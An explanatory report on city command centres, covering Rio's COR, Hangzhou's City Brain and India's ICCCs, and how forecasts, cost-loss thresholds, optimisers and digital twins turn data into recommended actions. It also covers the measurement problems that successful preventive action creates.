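# City command centres: AI recommendations and the shift from reactive to proactive operation

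## What is a city command centre, and what would make it proactive?

A city command centre is a control room where several city services, such as traffic, drainage, policing and waste collection, share data and coordinate their response to problems. Some cities call it an operations centre. India, which has opened one in each of the 100 cities of its national Smart Cities Mission, calls it an Integrated Command and Control Centre (ICCC). Staff in the centre monitor the city, decide what needs doing and pass the work to line departments, the agencies that do jobs on the ground such as pumping out water or cutting up a fallen tree.

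For most of their short history, city command centres have dealt with problems after a resident reported them or a camera showed them. Suppliers and governments now promote software that forecasts problems and recommends a specific action before anybody calls. A centre's ability to act on a recommendation depends on who is in the room and whom they can direct.

### Inside the room

Rio de Janeiro has one of the best-documented centres, the Centro de Operações e Resiliência. According to the World Bank's *Watching Over Rio de Janeiro* (2013), 400 people worked there in shifts around the clock, watching video from 900 cameras on an 80-square-metre screen. The centre has grown since. *Rio Operations Center*, a profile by Brazil's national laboratory for scientific computing (LNCC), lists 500 staff, 2,500 cameras and about 1,200 recorded incidents a month. By the G20 summit of November 2024,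 the centre had more than 4,000 cameras, according to the case study *Urban resilience in major events*. The video wall now covers 104 square metres, and since March 2023 the sign on it has shown the colour of the city's current alert stage, according to Rio City Hall's *COR gains an LED sign in the Situation Room* (2023).

Rio de Janeiro built its command centre mainly because of rain, though visitors notice the cameras. In 2013 the controllers already had a weather radar with a range of 250 kilometres and more than 100 rain gauges. *O Centro de Operações e Resiliência (COR-Rio) frente aos eventos extremos* (Oliveira, Machado and Ribeiro, 2025) also lists 162 sirens in high-risk areas, 800 electronic traffic-enforcement devices and alerts from drivers using the navigation app Waze. In Auric, a new industrial city in India, the plan is to bring the control systems of the water and power networks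 into the centre, along with residents' complaints pinned to a map, according to U4SSC's *Digital solutions for integrated city management and use cases*, a United Nations-backed guide.

Most of the people at the desks work for other agencies. Prefeitura do Rio's *Decreto Rio Nº 53566* (2023) requires 17 municipal bodies, including the centre itself, to keep posts there day and night. They include civil defence, the geotechnical institute, the lighting and street-cleaning companies, the traffic engineers, and the health and education departments. State police, the fire service and the metro operator also send staff. The control room coordinator brings all the agencies together three times a day, according to AS/COA's *Melding Technology and Urban Management*.

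A contractor called the system integrator connects the centre's cameras, sensors and departmental databases to one platform and often helps to run it afterwards. IBM had that role in Rio and put up a significant share of the money, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *Rio de Janeiro's centre of operations*. In India the integrator also supplies much of the staff. The Ministry of Housing and Urban Affairs' *ICCC Maturity Assessment Framework (IMAF) 2.0* (2023), a guide for rating the centres, gives marks for the share of contracted integrator staff who turn up. It also sets a minimum of half the technical team to be hired directly by the city's own Smart City company, which suggests that the ministry worries about leaving the knowledge with the contractor.

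A command centre with many screens may still have no authority to give orders. Rio has given its centre more authority than most cities have. Staff seated there remain employees of their own agencies, but the 2023 decree obliges them to follow the centre's operations coordinator on how to respond to an incident. The head of each agency stays responsible for what its crews do, so the coordinator can direct the drainage agency's representative, who must then get a crew moving through the agency's own chain of command. Civil defence has worked directly under the centre's supervision since a decree of February 2023, according to the Subsecretaria de Proteção e Defesa Civil's *Plano de Contingência* (2023).

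Indian centres have less authority over city departments, at least on paper. The ministry urges line departments to post staff at the centre, and it rewards cities that share their analysis with the relevant department "for taking necessary action". But none of its 50 management indicators measures whether the centre can make the department act. Pressure to act comes instead from a fortnightly review by the city's commissioner or the chief executive of the Smart City company.

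### One flooded underpass, twice

An underpass in an Indian city might fill with water during a monsoon storm. The steps in the ministry guide's flood scenario fit this case well.

In the reactive version, the response starts when a driver phones or an operator spots standing water on a camera. The operator checks the picture, opens a case and pins it to the map. Opening the case starts a standard operating procedure, a written rule for who does what when a given event occurs. The drainage department's representative sends a crew with a pump. The traffic police close the road, electronic signs divert drivers, and residents nearby get a text message. When the camera shows a dry road and the departments report that they have finished, the operator closes the case. The software records the time of each step. When IBM described Rio's emergency alert system in 2011, it stressed that tracking each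 response from start to finish lets responders correct their procedures afterwards. These corrections save time only after the water has arrived.

The proactive version starts the day before, when the weather service forecasts heavy rain. In a coastal city, the tide tables may show that high water will coincide with it. Software lays the forecast over a map of places that flooded in earlier storms; the ministry's scenario has maps of the areas at risk over the next 24 to 72 hours. The underpass appears as a red dot. For this warning to have any effect, a person or program has to turn it into a proposal that a department can carry out, such as clearing the drain that night, parking a pump beside it, and closing the road when the water sensor reaches a set level. That level is a trigger, the measured or forecast value at which a procedure starts. If the drainage department agrees and the storm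 comes, the road closes while it is still passable, and the case ends much as before.

If the storm misses the city, somebody still has to close the case, and a crew has spent the night beside a dry road, perhaps while another underpass needed it. If the storm comes and the underpass stays dry, the log can't show whether the clean drain prevented a flood or no flood was coming. Reactive work can be judged by the response times in the log, but the success of proactive work mostly isn't recorded, so judging it takes comparisons with places or periods that went without it.

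Reactive operation means acting after someone has reported or observed an incident. Proactive operation means acting on a forecast or a detected risk before the incident occurs or grows. A centre that reroutes traffic around a flooded underpass before the queue blocks a hospital entrance is reacting to the flood but acting proactively to limit the congestion.

Rio has written a version of this line into law in Prefeitura do Rio's *Decreto Rio Nº 53525* (2023), which defines five operational stages for the whole city. At stage 1 there is little or no impact on daily routine. The same is true at stage 2, but the city has identified risks that could cause an impact. At stage 3 the impact has begun and calls for a prompt response. Stage 4 covers severe impact, and stage 5 covers severe impact beyond the city's normal capacity, when the city must convene a crisis cabinet. Stage 2 is the proactive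 one, and risks other than storms can trigger it. The city was at stage 2 from 13 to 19 November 2024 because of the security operation around the G20.

Some proactive work doesn't need a forecasting model. The ministry suggests, for example, a dashboard that tracks drain cleaning in the two months before the monsoon and alerts the commissioner when the work falls behind schedule. For the imaginary underpass, such a dashboard could matter more than anything the software does on the night.

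### How cities came to build them

City command centres combine features of two older kinds of facility. Emergency operations centres, which in the United States go back to civil defence, bring officials from many agencies together in a crisis to set strategy, and leave tactical decisions to commanders in the field. Traffic control rooms run all the time but serve one department. A city command centre brings many agencies together and runs all the time. An urban-planning article, *Smart cities* (2014), argues that managing a city by real-time monitoring and control is the same idea that planners debated in the 1970s as "urban cybernetics", cybernetics being the study of control through feedback.

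Rio built its centre in a hurry. In April 2010 floods and mudslides killed more than 200 people in the state and left 15,000 homeless, according to The Next Web's *How Data is Making Rio de Janeiro a Smarter City* (2011), and the mayor admitted that the city's preparedness was "less than zero". The Centre for Public Impact puts the deaths within the city at 68, and 34 people died on a single hillside, Morro dos Prazeres. Officials visited alert centres in Madrid, Seoul and New York. According to *Rio de Janeiro, Brazil*, an entry for the Guangzhou Award, an international prize for city governments, a municipal decree of 23 December 2010 created the centre and put it in charge of the city's daily operations as well as its emergencies. It opened on 31 December, in time for the next rainy season.

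Forecasting was part of the plan from the start. When IBM (2010) announced its agreement with the city that December, it promised that its researchers would develop high-resolution weather and hydrological forecasts, with flash floods and landslides in mind. The goal of acting early is therefore as old as the best-known centre and predates recent AI, so the fair question about newer software is what it adds to radar, gauges and rainfall triggers for sirens.

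Hangzhou, in eastern China, started with traffic. The local government and the technology company Alibaba began developing its City Brain together in 2016. The system monitors road conditions through cameras and adjusts the traffic lights in response. By 2020 the city had extended it to 11 areas, including health care and general city administration, and it handled about 120 million pieces of data a day, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier*. The government's account also reports shorter drives, but this needs independent testing. Several other gains don't depend on prediction. For instance, hospital patients can pay once for a whole stay because the city linked previously separate databases.

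India prioritised building many centres, 100 in all. About half were running in January 2021, when the ministry issued its first assessment guide, and all were running by October 2023. During the Covid-19 pandemic, cities used their centres as "war rooms" to manage the outbreak.

### Three levels of use, and what they leave out

The ministry's 2023 framework sorts everything an Indian command centre does into three levels, and cities earn marks for sorting the uses of their own centres in the same way.

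Level 1 is situational awareness, such as watching for waterlogging on camera or seeing which streetlights are out. At level 2, the centre carries out standard operating procedures across departments, such as sending out emergency vehicles or notifying the pollution authority when a reading passes its threshold. Level 3 is titled "decision support enabled by Data Analytics", which sounds like the point where a centre starts to tell departments what to do next.

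For the most part it isn't. The ministry's two examples of level 3 are the analysis of road accidents and the pattern of crime incidents. Its sample indicators for waste collection at this level include staff attendance, vehicle breakdowns and manure sales. Those for mobility include the reduction in stoppage time and the percentage of streets with footpaths, and one for disasters is the number of flood warnings in the last three months. A good manager could use these indicators to make decisions, but they describe the past and don't include recommendations. Even the "insights" that centres earn marks for sharing don't include proposals. In the ministry's example, the centre tells a department that accidents keep happening at one junction, and the department works out why and what to do.

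There are exceptions. Level 3 also includes predicting flooded areas and forecasting residents' complaints, and the framework's annex outlines uses that end in a proposed action, such as the shortest route for a garbage truck. Rainfall forecasting, though also predictive, is at level 1. A higher level therefore does not necessarily mean more proactive operation, and a city that reports many level 3 uses may not be acting on any forecasts.

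Another part of the ministry's document does cover recommendations. It lists four types of analytics: descriptive (what happened), diagnostic (why), predictive (what will happen) and prescriptive, the ability to "propose best course of action". The scoring gives prescriptive analytics little weight, though. A centre with two or three of the four types gets 10 marks out of 20, and a centre with all four gets 20. A city that only describes and diagnoses past events therefore gets 10 marks, and adding predictions doesn't raise its score unless it also adds recommendations. Data management counts for a tenth of the overall management score, so adding both raises that score by only one point in a hundred.

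### Four modes of authority

Where software does propose an action, a city has to decide what happens if nobody in the room responds.

In advisory mode the system only makes suggestions, and people decide what to do and carry it out. Rio's centre worked this way on security for the 2024 G20 summit. It supplied camera feeds, location data and predictive analyses, and a separate regional security committee made the decisions.

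In approval mode, the system acts only if a person agrees. The closest example is again in Rio. As Oliveira and colleagues describe it, the centre changes the city's operational stage after assessing the weather, accidents or other critical events, and agencies must have protocols that match each stage. A person uses the data to choose the stage, and nothing changes until they do. This is only a loose match for approval mode, since neither Oliveira and colleagues nor the decree mentions software that proposes the stage.

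In veto mode, the system acts unless a person objects. Boston Consulting Group's *The AI-First City* (2026) describes something close to this, in which operators set thresholds, review AI-led actions, and override them when judgment requires it. The report names no city that runs a command centre that way. Its leading example, Singapore's operations centre, gives agencies alerts and risk forecasts that they use to coordinate their own decisions. This is advisory mode, and the consultancy concedes that Singapore is still working towards more.

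In automatic mode, the system acts alone. In Hangzhou, for example, City Brain switches traffic lights between red and green as conditions change.

A command centre can give software a different degree of control over each kind of action. It can let software time the traffic lights, have it ask for approval before closing a road, and treat a crowd forecast as advice. Automatic control has gone furthest where a single mistake delays traffic at a junction by a few seconds. Evacuating a hillside is a different sort of decision, even with an equally good forecast, because a mistake could do far more harm.

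### The claim to test

The firms that sell and advise on these centres make a strong case for proactive operation. An IBM brochure for its Intelligent Operations Center software lists the ability to "address potential problems before they occur" among a city's needs. Boston Consulting Group argues that AI lets cities move from reactive management to systems that predict, optimise and act across mobility, utilities and public safety, improving safety, resilience and finances. It also admits that after two decades of smart-city programmes, few cities have achieved real-time coordination between services.

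Its evidence from control rooms is weaker than the claim. It cites Singapore's response to every sensor or system incident within 15 minutes of detection, and a 180% rise in Seoul's real-time incident responses after the city connected the camera centres of its 25 districts. Both figures describe responses after something has gone wrong, so a centre could achieve them without ever acting on a forecast.

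The larger claim holds only if forecasts are right often enough, and early enough, for someone to use them. The recommendation must also reach a person who has a crew and the authority to send it. Residents must be better off than they would have been with a fast reaction, even after accounting for the nights crews spend waiting beside underpasses that don't flood.

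## How do past, live and forecast data become a recommended action?

A drainage crew might get an instruction at 3 p.m. to put a pump beside an underpass by 6 p.m. because the chance of flooding that night is 30%. Before the instruction goes out, software and staff collect readings, discard the bad ones, match the rest to one place and time, check whether anything is already happening, forecast the evening, compare the forecast with a trigger, and choose an action that somebody can carry out. An error at any step carries into the next, and the later steps mostly cannot detect it.

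Forecasting is only part of turning data into a recommended action. Calvello and Piciullo (2016), in *Assessing the performance of regional landslide early warning models*, distinguish the warning model from the warning system. The model relates rainfall to landslides and includes the procedure for deciding whether to warn. The system adds monitoring, communication and an emergency plan. An accuracy figure describes only the model, but residents' safety depends on the whole system.

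### Getting the records to agree

City data come from equipment that departments bought for their own purposes. According to Dublin City Council's *Flood Forecast/Warning*, Dublin tracks river, rainfall, tidal and waste water levels with gauges, cameras and weather stations. The operations platform of Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan in central China, holds 103 datasets on subjects from emergency response to land use. *UrbanDS* (2026), a paper on a language-model tool for working with such datasets, notes that finding and joining them by hand takes a lot of work.

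The first step is to clean the data. A level gauge choked with leaves can report the same depth for days, and a rain gauge with a broken connection may send zeros, just as it would in dry weather. Software can test each reading against physical limits, the gauge's own recent readings and those of its neighbours. It also needs a way to handle the readings it rejects. In *A Nowcasting System for Hydrometeorological Hazard Assessment of Landslides and Flooding*, which describes a system for the Rio de Janeiro region, Karam warns that bad input can halt a calculation meant to run continuously. He recommends small tests throughout the code that switch to an alternative calculation when one fails. A false zero that passes the tests is more dangerous than a halt, because operators can see a halt but a false zero leaves the map green.

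Records are hard to match because different sources may identify the same place differently. The drainage department may know the underpass by an asset number, the traffic police by the name of a junction, and a caller by the shop on the corner. The recorded times can differ too. If a resident complains at 19:40 about water that appeared at 19:00, and the software pairs the complaint with the 19:40 rain reading, the underpass seems to flood after the rain has eased. Enough records like that will put the trigger at the wrong rainfall level.

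The size of the area a forecast covers also matters. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes Google's flash-flood model for cities, which estimates whether a flash flood is likely in the next 24 hours within each 20-by-20-kilometre square. A city can use that estimate to put crews on standby, but not to choose between two underpasses.

How well a system appears to perform also depends on the rules for matching warnings to events. Calvello and Piciullo list ten choices that an analyst makes before counting successes, including the lead time, the area of analysis and the minimum interval between landslide events. If a warning ends at noon and a hillside gives way that evening, the analyst could count a success or, with different choices, a false alarm and a missed landslide.

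Once the records agree, the software can look for an event that has already begun. Detection works best with two independent signals. According to Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026), the weather authority in Nanyang, a city in central China, has combined its weather data with video from underpasses, tunnels and river embankments so that forecasters can compare instrument readings with conditions on the ground. Detection is central to reactive operation, but proactive operation also needs it because detected floods become historical data for later forecasts.

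### What each kind of data supplies

Historical records show how many millimetres of rain in an hour have put water on the road at this underpass, how a high tide changes that figure, and how often the underpass floods at all. Software needs these records to turn a rain forecast into a chance of flooding. Google lacked them for flash floods, which often happen far from any river gauge and of which nobody had kept a worldwide record. Its researchers used the company's language model to extract the places and dates of floods from news reports, then trained the forecasting model on that data.

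That repair still left out floods that no journalist reported, so a correct alert for one of them counts as a false alarm. When Zlydenko and Cohen's team audited 100 alerts per continent by hand, many of the apparent false alarms turned out to be real floods. A city that built its history from complaints would have the same problem, because a neighbourhood whose residents rarely phone would look drier than it is. History also becomes outdated when the city installs a bigger pump or somebody paves a field uphill.

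Live readings supply the starting point. Thirty millimetres of rain may drain away harmlessly if the pipes are empty, but flood the road if they are still full from the morning. When the live feed fails, the software has to assume a starting water level, and if that level is too low, it will miss the flood. Infrequent readings can be as harmful. If the gauge reports once an hour and the underpass fills in 40 minutes, it can flood between two readings.

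Forecasts give a command centre more time to act. With only history and live readings, a centre can still act a little early, because water takes a while to travel from a gauge upstream, but beyond that it can only react. For the next few hours, forecasters use nowcasting, which projects rain forward in fine detail from the latest observations. The system in *MW-Nowcast* (2026) looks six hours ahead and produces an ensemble, which is many versions of the coming rain. The chance of heavy rain at a spot is the share of versions in which the rain there passes a chosen rate, so if 6 out of 20 versions pass it, the chance is 30%. Any delay in delivering a nowcast shortens the warning it gives, so a six-hour forecast that reaches the control room two hours late covers only the next four hours.

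A pilot in Dublin combines ten years of historical data, live river levels and rainfall, and the national weather service's forecasts, according to South East Radio's *AI Flood Prediction Project Could Be Rolled Out Nationwide*. The council and its contractor, EMR, want to warn both council staff and homeowners. *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin* (Costa, 2026) puts the warning time at 13 to 21 hours. That time is useful only if enough of the warnings are right, and how many is enough can be calculated.

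### When a forecast justifies preparing

Staff who receive a forecast of a 30% chance of flooding still need a rule for deciding whether to send a crew. *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in FIM*, a British technical report on flood incident management, describes three ways to set one. Staff can use judgement and local knowledge to choose a threshold probability, such as 20%, 40% or 60%. They can calculate that threshold from the costs and benefits of acting. They can also estimate the average damage across all the forecast water levels and act if it exceeds the cost of acting. This third method makes fuller use of the forecast but requires a known relationship between water level and damage.

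Weather researchers call this calculation from costs and benefits the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on a Google DeepMind weather model, traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Let C be the cost of preparing and L the loss that preparing would prevent. L excludes damage that would happen either way, because it adds the same amount to both options. A city that prepares pays C for certain, while a city that doesn't prepare loses L with probability p, or p × L on average. Preparing is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, so the rule is to prepare when p exceeds C/L. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) applies the same rule to heat warnings.

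Suppose a crew and a pump beside the underpass cost 20,000 for the night, in any currency, and would prevent a flood costing 100,000. The threshold for sending them is then 20%, so a 30% forecast justifies it, even though the road will stay dry on seven out of ten such nights. If clearing the drain costs 2,000 and avoids 40,000 of the damage, its threshold is only 5%. A 10% forecast would therefore justify clearing the drain but not sending the crew and pump.

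A real warning system sometimes raises false alarms and sometimes misses floods, so the next step is to test it over a whole season. In an example season of 100 rainy evenings, 10 would bring a flood if nobody prepared. The system warns on 32 evenings and is right on 8.

| Policy | Crews sent | Floods without a crew | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 0 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Always prepare | 100 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
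| Follow 32 warnings, 8 of them right | 32 | 2 | 840,000 |
| Follow 42 warnings, 8 of them right | 42 | 2 | 1,040,000 |

Following the 32 warnings costs the city 640,000 for crews, and the two missed floods cost another 200,000. Two standard measures describe this record. The hit rate is the share of real events for which a warning was given, which is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed, which is 24 out of 32, or 75%. Even with this many false alarms, the system saves the city 160,000 compared with never preparing.

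With ten more false alarms, the city gets 42 warnings for the same 8 hits. The hit rate is still 80%, but the false alarm ratio rises to 81% and the city spends 40,000 more than if it had ignored the forecasts. The break-even point is 40 warnings. Each warning costs C and each correct one saves L, so following the warnings saves money only if the share that are correct is above C/L, which is 20% here. That share is 25% in the better system and 19% in the worse one. The hit rate alone doesn't show whether a system saves money, since a supplier can reach 100% by warning every evening.

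By the same test, some official warnings look more useful than their scores suggest. Zlydenko and Cohen estimate that flash-flood warnings from the US National Weather Service have a hit rate of 22% and that 44% of the warnings are correct, though they consider the 44% too low because some floods go unreported. Although the warnings miss nearly four floods in five, acting on them would still be worthwhile for an action with a threshold of 0.2, because 44% is well above 20%. Missed floods leave the city no worse off than it was without warnings, unless staff have come to rely on the system and stopped watching the cameras.

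The false alarm rate, a measure with a confusingly similar name, is the share of evenings without a flood on which the system warned anyway, which in the example is 24 out of 90, or 27%. *Small-Area Precipitation Forecasting and Drought--Flood Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Regularized Recurrent Networks* (2026) tested a plain rainfall threshold on data from Taiwan and Texas and found that it raised false alarms in 31–34% of the heavy-rain episodes that weren't floods, partly because a small, intense storm cell can pass the threshold without soaking the whole river basin. At that rate, the 90 evenings without a flood would produce about 30 false alarms, and a system with 8 hits would only just pay for itself. However, the paper defined a flood by the amount of rain over the basin, not by water observed in the streets.

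Forecasters often measure a system's worth by its relative economic value, where 0 means no better than the best policy without a forecast and 1 means perfect. In the example, acting on a perfect forecast would mean sending 10 crews at a cost of 200,000, so the most any system could save is 800,000. The system with 32 warnings scores 0.2 and the one with 42 scores minus 0.05. Published scores tend to be too high because researchers usually try every possible trigger and report the best result, while a command centre has to choose its trigger before the season starts. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) describes its figures as the maximum potential value.

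The C/L rule also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that floods follow about 30% of the forecasts that give a 30% chance. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes users who haven't checked this as taking the forecast at face value. If floods actually follow only 15% of the 30% forecasts, each crew sent out on such a forecast costs 20,000 and avoids an average loss of 15,000. Checking calibration takes years of records, because with ten floods in a hundred evenings, a single flood moves the hit rate by ten percentage points.

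Even with calibrated forecasts, the C/L rule treats each evening as a separate decision and assumes a crew is always available. If three underpasses pass the threshold on a night when the city has one pump, the rule recommends action at all three. In *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions*, Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues studied forecast thresholds that trigger aid automatically, and they caution that such calculations are accurate in real humanitarian work only under certain conditions.

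### A correct warning can come too late

Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. It has to be longer than the time needed to act, which is easy to underestimate. Suppose a warning arrives two hours before a road floods. The operator takes 15 minutes to check it, the drainage department takes 30 minutes to find a crew, the crew takes 40 minutes to drive there through the rain, and clearing the drain takes 45 minutes. The response takes 130 minutes in total, so the crew is still working when the road floods.

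A correct warning that comes too late counts as a hit under the usual scores, but the city has paid for the crew and still suffered the loss. If two of the eight correct warnings in the example come too late, the season costs 1,040,000, the same as with ten extra false alarms. A centre can fix this by shortening the 30 minutes it takes to find a crew, without changing the forecast.

Warning earlier means relying on less accurate forecasts. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* describes the resulting dilemma. A city can act on a poor forecast while there is time for the most effective measures, or wait for a better forecast and settle for less effective ones. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, found that estimates of the value of flood warning systems seldom account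 for forecast errors. Claims about early warning should therefore include the error rate at that lead time. Zlydenko and Cohen write that 12 hours' notice can cut flash-flood damage by 60%, but this can only be true of warnings that are correct and acted on.

Cities can avoid part of the dilemma by acting in stages. Cheap actions with low thresholds, such as clearing drains and asking a crew to stay on call, can go ahead the day before on a vague forecast. The decision on the pump can wait for a better forecast six hours ahead, and the decision to close the road can wait for a reading from the water sensor. Each stage has its own C, L and deadline. The earlier actions also make the later ones faster, because the city doesn't need 30 minutes to find a crew that is already on call.

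### Rules, optimisers and digital twins

The simplest way to choose an action once a forecast has passed a trigger is a fixed rule, which ties one condition to one response. Rio uses fixed rules for its landslide warnings. The city compares the rain in its gauges with set thresholds, and each warning level corresponds to an expected density of landslides, as Calvello and Piciullo describe. Rules are quick, work with a handful of sensors, and let anyone check afterwards whether the system did what it should have. A rule can also be proactive if its condition is a forecast, such as "Send the pump when the chance of flooding passes 20%."

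Rules work poorly when actions compete for the same resources. Suppose two underpasses pass their thresholds and the city has one pump. The first has a 30% chance of flooding and an avoidable loss of 100,000, and the second has a 25% chance and an avoidable loss of 200,000. The pump should go to the second, where it prevents an average loss of 50,000 rather than 30,000, even though the first is more likely to flood. With dozens of sites, several crews and roads closing through the evening, nobody can write a rule for every combination.

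An optimiser searches possible plans for the one that best meets an objective without breaking any constraints. Its designers set the objective, a quantity to minimise or maximise, and the constraints, which are limits such as the number of crews or the capacity of a pump.

*From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an optimiser against a fixed rule on a simulation of a real sewer network in eastern China. Rain and sewage share pipes there, so heavy rain floods streets and pushes diluted sewage out of the system. Two stations with seven pumps control the flow. Under the stations' current rule, a pump starts when the water in its storage tank reaches a set level and stops at a lower one, so it starts only after the rain has begun.

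The optimiser used model predictive control. Every ten minutes it took the rain forecast and the current state of the network, simulated the next 30 minutes under many pump schedules, and picked the schedule with the least flooding and overflow. It carried out only the first ten minutes of that schedule, then started again with fresh data. Over ten real storms, flooding and overflow totalled about 172,000 cubic metres, 85% less than the roughly 1.17 million under the rule. The reduction in individual storms ranged from 79% to 95%. Tian and colleagues also tested a language-model agent, which did better than the rule and worse than the optimiser in every storm.

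The optimiser had error-free rain forecasts, complete knowledge of water levels and flows in the network, and unlimited computing time, which no city could provide. Each ten-minute step took more than 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) to compute, so in a real storm the answer would have arrived too late to use. Tian and colleagues say that these assumptions are unrealistic and that they wanted a near-optimal benchmark. The 85% is best read as roughly how much a better choice of actions could achieve on that network if the data were perfect.

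An optimiser also works only towards the objective it is given. In this study, a cubic metre of water in a street counted the same as a cubic metre of overflow into a river. Residents and anglers might weigh them differently, so someone has to decide what weight each should get.

The third method is to test the options in a digital twin, a computer model of the city fed with its data. Staff simulate each option, such as opening one reservoir now and holding another back, and compare the results. *FlowsDT* (2025) describes a flood twin that can simulate invented storms for planning or use live radar data for forecasting.

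Ningbo, on China's east coast, uses a digital twin to manage its 16 main flood-control reservoirs. Releasing too much water before a storm can leave the city short afterwards, and releasing too little leaves no room for the flood. According to Global Times, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, an AI model now simulates the whole river basin in five to ten seconds, down from five to ten minutes. The software updates its recommended releases every five minutes, and human dispatchers make the adjustments. In five minutes the old model could finish one run at most, while the new one can finish at least 30, enough to compare quite different plans. The report includes no data on floods avoided or water saved.

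Fast simulations can still be inaccurate. Sun (2026), in *Climate Gambit*, reports that a flood model from Xi'an University of Technology covers more than 3 million computational units in 30 seconds, with errors below 15% on key measures of water movement. If depth forecasts had errors of up to 15%, a forecast of 30 centimetres in the underpass could mean an actual depth of about 26 to 35 centimetres. That range matters if the police close the road at 30.

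Optimisers and twins overlap, since Tian and colleagues' optimiser also ran its schedules through a simulation. In practice, an optimiser generates its own options and may find a plan that nobody had thought of, while staff using a twin usually compare a few plans they already had in mind. A well-chosen rule is probably enough for a single underpass. The more elaborate methods become worthwhile when many sites share the same pumps, pipes or crews.

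### Sending the task

A recommendation has to name the department, place, action, deadline and reason so that the recipient can accept or reject it. "High flood risk in zone 4" is only a warning. Before sending a recommendation, the software or the operator should remove any action the department can't carry out at the time, for example because the crew is on another job, the pump is out for repair, or the drainage department lacks the power to close a road. Many systems have better data on the weather than on shift rosters, so this check often falls to the department's representative in the room.

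Someone must also decide how long a recommendation stands. A forecast that changes every five minutes could send a crew back and forth across the city all evening. Tian and colleagues built their agent to keep a recommendation until new warning data arrives, partly to avoid constantly switching the pumps. The agent also returns to the station's old water-level rule whenever a proposed action fails a safety check. The same arrangement would probably work well for crews.

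The last part of the task is a record of what the department did and when, which anyone judging the forecast later will need.

### How successful action spoils the record

If the 32 crews in the example prevent all 8 floods, as the figure of 840,000 assumes, the season's log will contain 32 warnings with no flood after them and 2 floods without a warning. The scores calculated from that log will be a hit rate of zero and a false alarm ratio of 100%, even though the system has saved the city 160,000.

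Researchers use the term performative prediction for cases where a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would alter the economy and so make itself wrong. They give the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it. Such a forecast is self-negating, as is a flood warning that leads to the road being kept dry. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains. This is the danger in policing, where a patrol sent to a predicted trouble spot will record more crime there.

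Morgenstern distinguished between natural and social events, and the distinction applies to a command centre's forecasts. A rain forecast does not affect the rain, so a city can always check it against the gauges. Once a crew acts on a forecast that an underpass will flood, however, its work may prevent the flood, and the outcome no longer shows whether the forecast was right. Centres that keep the two forecasts separate can at least continue to score the rain forecast.

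Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved in the 1950s that a public forecast can come true despite its own effects, provided that the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast changes. A rule that sends a crew once the forecast reaches a threshold can break that condition, because the outcome jumps at the threshold. Suppose that on certain evenings an underpass floods half the time if no crew comes and never if one does, and that a crew goes out when the forecast is 20% or higher. If the software forecasts 50%, the crew goes and the underpass never floods. If it forecasts 0%, the crew stays at home and the underpass floods on half of those evenings. No forecast of what will actually happen can be accurate in this case, so the software has to forecast the chance of a flood *if nobody acts*, which is also the probability that the C/L rule requires. Once crews start responding, though,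 the log no longer records that chance.

Retraining makes the problem worse. Engineers regularly update a model with the latest records, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the model's forecasts change the environment, the environment produces new data, and the next version of the model learns from that data. After a season of successful pumping, the underpass looks safe in the records, so the retrained model stops issuing flood warnings. The crews stay away, the floods return, and the next version starts issuing warnings again.

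Retraining doesn't always swing back and forth like this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues on when it settles. Let ε measure how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount, γ how strongly the model's error curves upward around its lowest point, and β how sharply the slope of that error responds to a change in the data. If ε is smaller than γ/β, meaning the data shift only mildly in response to the model, repeated retraining converges on one stable model. The all-or-nothing trigger at the underpass breaks that condition. Even when retraining settles, the stable model is only the best fit to the data it has produced, and another model might do better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a point to an echo chamber.

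Limited capacity distorts the data in another way. If a city sends enough waste trucks for 100 tonnes, the records may never show how much rubbish was left on the pavement on busier days. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) proves that a model which learns from such incomplete records drifts downward, even if it starts from the correct average. For example, if the true amount is 80, 100 or 120 tonnes equally often, and the 120-tonne days are missing, the recorded average is 90. If the city then sends trucks for 90 tonnes, the new records will include only the 80-tonne days. Mixing in older, complete data slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

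Medicine has a more severe version of the same problem. When doctors withdraw life support from a patient after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats this as a selective labels problem, in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes people can observe. One method it discusses uses differences between decision-makers. A city could do something similar if one district sends crews at a 20% forecast and another waits until 40%. The city could then see what happens without a crew on evenings with a 30% forecast by looking at the second district, as long as the two districts have similar drains.

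Most centres can't do even that yet. *Decision-centric approach to Impact Based Forecast verification* (2024), from the East African climate centre ICPAC, lists the obstacles, which are that detailed damage data are hard to collect and that it is difficult to establish whether an action worked. Better logging would help. For example, if a pump's meter shows that it moved hundreds of cubic metres of water out of an underpass, the pump was probably preventing a flood. A digital twin can simulate the same evening without the pump, although the twin's own errors will affect the result.

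The most reliable way to check how often floods really follow a given forecast is to hold back some crews at random. This costs least when the chance of a flood is at the cost-loss threshold, where sending a crew and not sending one cost the same on average. If that threshold is 20%, a city could choose at random on evenings with a 20% forecast and lose almost nothing. No city should try this where a flood could endanger people, such as on a hillside with homes, but it could reasonably start with a drain that occasionally floods a car park.

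## What do language models and AI agents add to a control room?

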